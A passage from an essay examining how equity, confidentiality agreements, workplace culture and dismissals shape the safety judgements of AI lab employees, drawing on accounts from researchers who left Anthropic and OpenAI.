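None of this shows what happened to individual employees' standards. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the promise to pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. A researcher who joined in 2024 because of that promise and is still there may have found Anthropic's reasons persuasive, or she may have got used to a company she would once have refused to join. One could test this by describing the 2026 rewrite to lab staff and telling half of them that OpenAI had made it. If Anthropic employees judged the change more harshly when they thought it was OpenAI's, something besides the quality of the argument would have to be persuading them.

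### Zarkesh on trusting competitors

New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026. According to 不懂经, they had known about the dangers of AI all along, and some had joined a lab because of those dangers, but they had lost trust in the companies and the people running them.

Zarkesh describes how such trust can be biased. He joined Anthropic believing that careful people should be the ones to develop powerful AI. If Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors, keeping it ahead seems altruistic. But this reasoning gives the company and its staff a reason to think badly of competitors, especially OpenAI, because the better OpenAI looks, the harder it is to justify racing against it.

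The lab researcher in the earlier example put the risk as things stand (R) at 20% and the risk if her lab stopped (R′) at 25%. Suppose she then learns that the competitor she feared is much more careful than she believed. Both estimates fall, but R′ falls further because it depends more on the competitor. If R is now 18% and R′ is 17%, then by her own reasoning her lab should stop. She might, without meaning to, avoid looking closely at evidence that would lead her to that conclusion.

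Zarkesh says this was deeply uncomfortable for people who think of themselves as altruists, himself included. He quit partly because he had begun to doubt that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, but he didn't appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until he had left. IT之家 reports that he called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, so he evidently noticed that his colleagues thought alike before he recognized how much this had affected him.

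Other former employees noticed something similar. Jeff Wu worked at OpenAI for six years, partly on controlling AI smarter than people, and then at Anthropic. He said that OpenAI emphasised AI's benefits and so had to play down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic emphasised the risks and so needed its competitors to be villains. Jacob Coxon, who also worked at both companies, said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China at Anthropic. The three men may have influenced one another, and all of them left, but the pattern they describe is specific enough to look for among people who stayed.

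OpenAI might also deserve the distrust. Zarkesh grants that being able to influence the industry from a competitive position has real value. He now thinks better of OpenAI partly because it published closely guarded figures on how its models improve, which he calls an olive branch. Those figures are new evidence, so some of his change of mind may not come from escaping a bias. He is also looking back on an opinion he has since rejected, as Bengio was.

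Zarkesh gave up his job and then had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media. A lab could separate the effects of these two changes by lending some researchers to other organisations for three months on full pay, with their equity still vesting. If they came back with a better opinion of competitors, it would mean that their colleagues had distorted their judgement more than their pay had.

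### What Coxon gave up, and what he saw

Coxon worked on making models more capable, first at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic from May 2026. Neither he nor Zarkesh is a safety researcher in the sense used here. Both were closer to the work that makes a lab money, so their experience may not be typical of safety teams.

He resigned in September, after four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he left with none. He therefore had nothing more to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, and could in theory profit if his warnings hurt Anthropic and helped its competitor. But he was warning about the whole industry, and a backlash against AI would hurt OpenAI too.

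Axios doesn't say how much the shares were worth. If, for example, he had a four-year grant worth $4 million that vested evenly, with the first batch after six months, waiting two more months would have brought him $500,000 on top of his salary. Axios points out that others who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested.

According to 不懂经, a conversation about Anthropic's research plans for the following year finally convinced Coxon to leave. He had expected all of society to take superintelligence seriously as it came closer. Instead, some of the people involved no longer counted on governments to regulate it in time, and thought international cooperation even less likely. Coxon also said that staying at a lab is a way to cope with powerlessness, because people there can at least watch the next model being trained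 and feel that they are taking part. That may be why some of his colleagues accepted the AI race, but he was at Anthropic too briefly to see whether they came to accept it there or already had when they joined.

He told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in oversight. His admission that he hadn't seen such compromises makes him more credible, because someone trying to justify his resignation would have been tempted to claim that he had.

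Asked on television whether he believed that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that the concerns behind Coxon's resignation weren't mainly about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost immediately, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a critic's account. Each man had a reason to favour his own interpretation, but Coxon is the better authority on what he meant.

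### Agreements that pay for silence

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company required him to sign an agreement not to criticise it if he wanted to keep his vested equity. He had worked there on AI governance for about two years and tried to change things from the inside. He said OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them, and then doing nothing. He refused to sign but, according to 不懂经, kept his equity in the end.

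He couldn't be sure of that when he refused. If E is the value of the vested equity and p is the chance that the company takes it away, the expected price of refusing is

> p × E

Someone with $1 million in equity who sees a 30% chance of losing it by speaking out faces an expected loss of $300,000, which most people would want to avoid. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but an agreement can keep people quiet even if the company never enforces it.

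Such agreements also distort what the public learns from departures. Suppose ten people leave a lab, four of them think it is reckless, and three of those four sign an agreement. Outsiders hear from one critic and may conclude that the other nine had no complaints. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they approved of the company.

Confidentiality rules have a similar effect. Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025, according to Landymore's *Doom and Gloom*. He left in February 2026. In his published resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he praised his colleagues' kindness and sincerity but wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

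Sharma gave no examples, and Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". One reason, according to a footnote, is that confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing two internal documents he had written about these pressures. He left a senior job without definite plans and thought about taking a poetry degree. Anthropic published its rewritten policy about two weeks after his last day, but the letter does not connect his resignation to it.

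Sharma's documents could be better evidence than his letter, because he wrote them while he still worked at Anthropic and had no resignation to justify. The company could publish them with any secrets removed. Until it does, readers can't tell whether he was describing serious failures or the ordinary compromises of a large organisation.

People who stay also face restrictions. Anthropic must approve anything Carlsmith publishes about his work there, and AI academics generally publish far less after moving to industry. Someone who reads only lab researchers' publications will learn less about the researchers' doubts than about the results their employers are willing to share.

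### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and reports that the case involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the weeks before.

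OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken "the trust essential to our work". It didn't say what they had shared or with whom, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, and that OpenAI defended firing them.

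Both sides could be partly right. A lab has good reasons to control its secrets, since thieves and hostile governments want them, and it can't let every employee decide alone what to hand over. But an outside evaluator can't check much without information the lab would prefer to keep private. To judge whether OpenAI was punishing dissent, it would help to know how the company treats employees who break the same rules for reasons that don't embarrass it.

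Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they are likely to make other employees more careful. A researcher at OpenAI who has doubts about a model now knows that three colleagues who cared about safety lost their jobs after dealing with an outside evaluator. If she says less from now on, that would not be evidence that she has stopped worrying.

Highly paid researchers don't always stay silent. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes top researchers who are so hard to replace that they can criticise their employers in public and sometimes change company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of these researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees say they also helped persuade OpenAI to work with lawmakers on regulation instead of resisting it.

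The scarcity that makes these researchers expensive also gives them some protection. A researcher who could get an equally good offer elsewhere within a week risks less by speaking out than a junior colleague on a quarter of her salary. So even if a survey found more public criticism among the best-paid staff, it wouldn't show that money hadn't affected their judgement, because they might just have less to fear.

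### How far to trust the leavers

The people who leave a lab over safety were probably among its most worried employees already. They also have a decision to justify, and someone who has given up a fortune and a circle of friends would find it painful to conclude that the lab was fine. People who stay would have similar trouble concluding that it was reckless. Zarkesh writes that he became more convinced of some of his doubts in the months after he left. He may have learned more, or he may have been justifying his choice to himself.

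Leaving can also bring rewards. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios, and a former insider with a warning can expect invitations from journalists and campaigners. Sharma received some too, but chose a period of silence instead. This attention gives leavers a reason to sound alarmed, although probably few people would give up a lab's equity for it.

People who stay because they are content have little reason to write about it. If 100 employees leave or consider leaving, and ten of them resign in protest and publish critical essays, readers will see nothing from the other 90. Some who stay speak up. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed his concerns, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called the race towards self-improving AI risky and said he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules (Fortune, 2026). But they tend to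 speak about the industry as a whole. Detailed accounts of how a job changed someone's thinking come almost entirely from people who have left that job.

These accounts are most useful for showing how a job might influence someone's judgement. Zarkesh's letter, for example, could give a researcher the idea of surveying lab staff about how much they trust each competitor. The accounts can't show how common the influence is, or that the person's earlier view was wrong, because a belief held for bad reasons may still be true.

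People who left for reasons unrelated to AI would be better witnesses. A researcher who quits Anthropic because her husband found a job in another city has no protest to defend and, provided she has sold her shares, no reason to flatter her old employer. If she too found after a few months that she had been unfair to OpenAI, Zarkesh's experience would be much harder to dismiss as self-justification. Labs lose people for such reasons every month, but hardly anyone asks them what they think.
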